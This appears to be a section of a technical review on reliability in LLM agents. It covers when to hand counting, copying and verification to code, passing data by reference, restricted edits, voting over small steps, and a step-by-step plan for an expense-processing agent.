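In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) proved that a model with a code interpreter can reliably produce some outputs that the same model almost never produces without one. Their proof uses an idealized hash function, which turns any input into $m$ random-looking bits. The interpreter can compute those bits, while a model without it has to guess them and guesses correctly with probability $2^{-m}$.

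That case is extreme, because real hash functions follow a procedure that a model could in principle carry out step by step in text. Lin and Xu's other argument covers such procedures. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but checking them one by one in text takes tokens in proportion to how many numbers there are. So for any token limit, there is a problem size beyond which only the code version fits.

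The estimate of a few dozen tokens includes the program but not its data. If the model has to type 300 amounts into the program, the number of tokens grows with the list, and so does the risk of copying errors like those Dai and Fan found in tool calls. The program should therefore read the amounts from a file.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, found that writing code improved models' accuracy almost entirely because the code was run, rather than because writing it made the models more systematic. They gave six models 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as arithmetic, sorting and graph search. The models got 17.2% right when they reasoned in words, and 17.4% when they wrote a program and then worked through it in text. When Python ran the same programs, 48.8% of the answers were right.

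Their analysis also shows when running the code would be a mistake. Let $P$ be the share of programs that give the right answer, $e$ the chance that the model goes wrong when it works through a correct program, and $r$ the chance that it reaches the right answer in spite of a faulty one. The gain from running the code is then

$$P e - (1-P)\,r.$$

In the experiment, the first term was 33.1% and the second 1.6%. Dividing the first by the share of correct programs gives an $e$ of about 68%, and dividing the second by the share of faulty programs gives an $r$ of about 3%. Running the code would do worse only on steps where programs are usually wrong and the model often answers correctly anyway, which might include deciding which category an unusual expense belongs to.

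Even with execution, more than half of the answers were wrong. None of the six models was among the best of its time, but Tong and colleagues report broadly similar results for frontier models on a subset of the problems.

Once code does the calculating, reading the input can become the weak point. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, gave Gemini 3.8 Flash drawings of dot grids with some of the lines between neighbouring dots missing. The model had to work out, for example, how many routes lead from one corner to the opposite one without visiting a dot twice. When it reasoned in text, it got 2 of 292 questions with answers of a million or more right. When it had an exact list of the lines and could write code, it got 57 of 60 right on grids of 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 dots.

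When the model read the grid once from the picture alone, it missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines and 0.8% of the vertical ones. A 10-by-10 grid has about 150 lines, so the model would typically make two or three mistakes, and exact code would then count routes through the wrong grid.

Liu's results also suggest that complexity class alone is a poor basis for forecasting whether a model will do a subtask reliably. The drawings made it possible to pair questions that look alike but belong to different classes. When the model worked in text, the size of the answer affected its accuracy far more than the class did.

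A tool also doesn't help if the model doesn't call it. *CodeSteer* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given a code interpreter, used code for difficult multiplications but answered medium-difficulty ones in text, sometimes wrongly. A harness can require the tool, for example by accepting a count only if it comes from a query.

### Passing references instead of data

An agent can avoid retyping data by passing a reference to it. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents*, Labate, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) wrap each tool in a layer that stores large results in memory and gives the model a short path to them. When the model passes that path to another tool, the layer replaces it with the stored data.

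In one test, a tool produced a grid of 2,097,152 numbers describing a molecule, and another tool needed that grid to find similar molecules. An agent built on Llama 4 Maverick finished the job with about 1,234 tokens per run by passing a reference to the grid. Pasting the grid into the model's input would have taken about 20.8 million tokens, far more than the model can read. Both methods worked on a smaller job, finding the ingredients in a product safety sheet, where using references cut average token use from 6,411 to 842 and average time from 43 seconds to 11.

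Labate and colleagues measured cost but didn't measure copying errors, so the case for better accuracy is inferred from the copying tests. Strong models copy strings such as a path with a long random identifier almost perfectly. If the model mistypes the path, the tool will usually report an error because nothing exists there, whereas a list of amounts with one missing looks normal.

*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the model writes code that works on objects inside a running program and refers to them by name. For the related practice of storing long tool outputs in files, Jarmak found only two practitioners' accounts and no strong studies. Jarmak also advises recording whether each stored result is complete, because an agent could otherwise pass on a reference to an incomplete file without detecting the problem.

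The model has to copy some text itself, such as a clause it quotes in a letter. Constraining the copying during generation helps only partly. CopyGen, from Zhang and colleagues, raised Qwen3-8B's exact matches on contracts from 16% to 35%.

### Steps that mix reading and calculation

Many steps combine calculation and reading. In Oolong's questions, for example, the model has to label almost every entry before the labels can be counted. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) keeps the whole input outside the model, as a variable in a Python session. The model sees only the input's length and first few words. It writes code that splits the text into pieces, and the code can call a model on each piece and combine the replies.

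GPT-5 scored 44 on Oolong when it read the text directly and 56 with this method. On a version of Oolong that asks about pairs of entries, the method raised its score from 0.1 to 58. Agents that could run code but still had the whole text in their context scored 38 and 40 on Oolong. A version of the method that kept the text in a variable but couldn't call a model on the pieces scored 36, lower than GPT-5 with no tools. Code can count labels, but a model has to read the entries to assign them, and this version couldn't divide that reading among separate model calls.

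These scores come from 50 Oolong questions and 20 questions about pairs, and a small replication had mixed results. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) ran 20 samples per setting, once each. The method raised DeepSeek v3.2's Oolong score from 0 to 42, although the zero was partly due to answers in the wrong format. It lowered Kimi K2's score from 87 to 60. On a simple needle test, both models got all 20 questions right without the method, but DeepSeek got 17 right and Kimi 18 with it. DeepSeek also took 89 seconds per question with the method, up from 4.

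Some of these failures had nothing to do with reading or counting. In one, Kimi K2 returned the Python command for printing the answer rather than the answer itself. The size of the losses is uncertain because there were so few samples, but when a model already does a simple lookup perfectly, adding a tool can't improve its accuracy and creates new ways to fail.

### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

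In DELEGATE-52, a basic set of tools lowered the final scores by about six points on average. This is weak evidence against tools in general, because Laban and colleagues deliberately left out any task that a short program could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet. Every task required some understanding of the text, so the benchmark had no steps like counting 300 receipts, where code helps most.

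The models also kept rewriting many files by hand. With the tools, they made roughly 8 to 12 tool calls per task and had to read two to five times as much text as they did without them.

Splitting a ledger by category is one of these mixed tasks, and the agent can divide it differently between the model and a script. The model reads the numbered lines and writes only a category for each number, and the script moves the lines. The model may still choose a wrong category, but it can't drop a line or change an amount, because it never writes out the ledger.

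For local changes, an agent can replace a few lines instead of a whole section. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that does this for scientific manuscripts and is part of Yang's own product. The model names a range of at most 40 lines and supplies the new text. The system keeps the change only if the document still compiles and every citation and result is on an approved list or in the experiment's log.

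Yang scripted the whole-section rewrites to change an unrelated sentence, so the paper's most striking figure, that this sentence changed in all 192 trials, means little. A test with a real model, Qwen3.7-Plus, is more useful. The system accepted 144 of the model's 192 edits, and 135 of those fixed the fault. The unrelated sentence still changed in eight of the accepted edits.

In all 48 rejected edits, the model had tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the system doesn't allow. With a prompt to turn such lines into comments instead, the system accepted every edit, and about 163 of them fixed the fault. Restricting how a model may edit can therefore cause failures that can't be predicted from any feature of the document, but a short trial will find them.

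The automatic checks only test whether a number appears in the log, so an edit that swaps a method's accuracy with the baseline's would pass.

### When a model does the checking

If a model does the checking, the check is a subtask too, with its own length, repetition and state to track. For example, to compare 300 copied amounts with the source, the model has to keep its place in two repetitive lists at once.

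Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, worked out which checks of this type a transformer can learn. A plan is a list of actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold after it. The plan is valid if every action's conditions hold when its turn comes and the goal is satisfied after the last action. They asked whether a model trained to verify short plans will also verify longer ones correctly.

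Take a bag of coloured balls, with actions that add a colour or remove it. The rules may forbid adding a colour that is already in the bag and removing one that isn't. Additions and removals of red then have to alternate, so red is in the bag exactly when

$$\text{red at the start} + \text{additions of red} - \text{removals of red} = 1.$$

C-RASP can do this count. Sarrof and colleagues proved that C-RASP can verify plans in every domain where each effect of an action changes something. It can also do so in every domain where actions only make things true, because one action that makes something true is then enough for it to stay true.

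If the rules allow redundant actions, such as removing red from a bag with no red in it, the counts no longer determine whether the bag contains red. The verifier has to find the last action that affected red, a latest-value lookup. Sarrof and colleagues constructed such a domain for which no C-RASP program exists.

Verification can be harder still when an action's effects depend on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a button turns some lights on if they are off and off if they are on. A light's final state depends on whether an odd or even number of presses affect it, so verifying a plan involves parity.

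Longer plans often mention objects that were absent from training. Sarrof and colleagues extended C-RASP to cover such objects and found the same division between domains. Their experimental results on several planning domains matched the theory.

The same division applies to office logs. Suppose a model has to verify that every invoice was approved when it was paid. If the accounting system blocks repeated approvals and withdrawals of approvals that don't exist, the model only has to compare the number of approvals and withdrawals for each invoice before payment. If the log may contain such entries, the model has to find the latest approval or withdrawal before each payment. In that case, a checker built on the same kind of model is likely to have trouble with the same long logs as the agent it checks. A short program that replays the log avoids the problem in both cases.

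### Splitting a job and voting on each step

If no program can do a step, the harness can run the same model on it several times and take a vote. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete more than a million steps without a mistake.

Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves.

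The system, MAKER, used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. Each prompt contained the strategy for solving the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position. MAKER repeated each call until one answer had three more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of $k$ votes, the right answer wins with probability

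$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a single vote per move, the chance of completing a million moves without an error is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The lead needed for a given reliability grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, so total calls grow in proportion to $s \ln s$.

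Small steps are essential to voting. If each call returned many moves, two correct votes would have to agree on all of them, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. The discarded answers tended to cluster at particular moves, so removing them reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

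Such clusters are the main danger for voting, because the formula assumes independent errors. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found none that it got wrong both times. Yet in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting. When a model is wrong more often than right at some step, voting makes the result worse. If it is right 40% of the time, voting until one answer leads by three votes gives the right answer only 23% of the time, so a single step like that would spoil about three runs in four.

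Repeating a count is probably a weak check. Dai and Fan found that models repeat their wrong counts so consistently that the errors can identify the model. If a model gets 197 in all three counts of a pile of receipts, that may be little evidence that there aren't 297.

Changing the input before asking a second time can help more than repeating the same request. Liu had Gemini 3.8 Flash read each of 96 large grids twice and settled disagreements with a close-up. When both readings used the same position, 57 of the final readings were exact. When the second used a rotated copy, 86 were exact. The model tended to miss the same lines in the same view, so without rotation both readings often contained the same mistake. Shuffling the records in a text list before a second count might have a similar effect, but this is a guess based on the results for drawings.

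MAKER's task was also unusually easy to split. Every move has one right answer, the position is short enough to pass on in full, and the prompt supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test execution rather than planning. In most office work, someone first has to work out how to divide the job, and some jobs may not divide well. A preliminary version of MAKER that divides tasks by itself gave promising results on multiplying long numbers.

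In *Position*, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) argue that developers usually divide work among agents by intuition, often by copying the roles in a human team. They propose measuring computation in passes through the model and asking how the number of passes grows with the size of the job.

Suppose an agent has to find duplicates among the 300 receipts. One call for every pair would take 44,850 calls. If a script first sorts the receipts by supplier and amount, the model only needs to compare neighbours, which takes 299. For short replies of similar length, the number of calls is a fair stand-in for the number of passes, and the comparison is possible before anyone builds either version. It doesn't show how reliable each call is, so it can't replace a forecast. (The sorted version would miss a duplicate whose amount contains a typing error.)

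### The expense agent, step by step

The table illustrates how the evidence applies to the six steps of the expense job. Nobody has tested it as a procedure.

| Step | Structure | Forecast | Strength of the evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy 40 invoice references | Distinct strings with a shared beginning | Few errors in the references, more in a separate list of repeated amounts | Moderate: Wen and colleagues and others tested similar strings, but not invoice lists | Tool: pass the file name and row numbers. If the model has to retype the list, a script compares it with the source |
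| 2. Count 300 receipts | Exact count of distinct records | A wrong total is likely without written reasoning and possible with it | Strong for identical items, weaker for distinct records, since tests stopped at 20 | Tool: a database query |
| 3. Find the latest approved rate | Latest of several matches | Risk grows with the number of earlier rates, and the likely error is an old rate | Moderate: theory, training tests and measurements agree, but the measurements are on older models | Tool: filter for approved rates and sort by date |
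| 4. Update a balance 60 times | Running total | Sudden collapse is unlikely with reasoning, occasional errors are not | Moderate: close to a tested task, but few models | Tool: a spreadsheet sum |
| 5. Split a ledger by category | Judgment on every line, plus a rewrite of the whole file | Usually little damage, occasionally a large loss | Weak on structure: small correlations in one model | Tool and check: the model assigns categories, a script moves the lines and confirms that each appears once, and a person reviews some categories |
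| 6. Write the summary | No single right answer | None from structure | None | Neither for the wording. A script checks the figures against steps 2 to 5 |

Four of the six decisions would be the same without a forecast of the model's reliability. Using ordinary software to count, sort, add or compare references costs so little that a company would do it even if the model were fairly reliable. Examining the task's structure helps mainly with finding steps that would benefit from software but look too simple to need it, such as copying a column of amounts.

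The hard decision is how many of the categories in step 5 a person should review. Suppose a review costs 0.10 per line, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong categories, and each wrong category would cost 10 to sort out later. Reviewing every line then pays if the model gets more than 1.25% of them wrong. At 2% the review saves 0.16 per line, but at 1% it saves only 0.08, which is less than it costs. The company can't work out from the structure of the task whether the error rate is 1% or 2%, so it would have to measure it. If the true rate is near 1.25%, a sample of 100 lines would contain one or two errors, too few to decide, and the company would need a sample of several thousand to distinguish the two rates with confidence. But so close to break-even, a wrong decision costs only a few hundredths per line, and the company may do better to review just the lines where two differently worded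 prompts give different categories.
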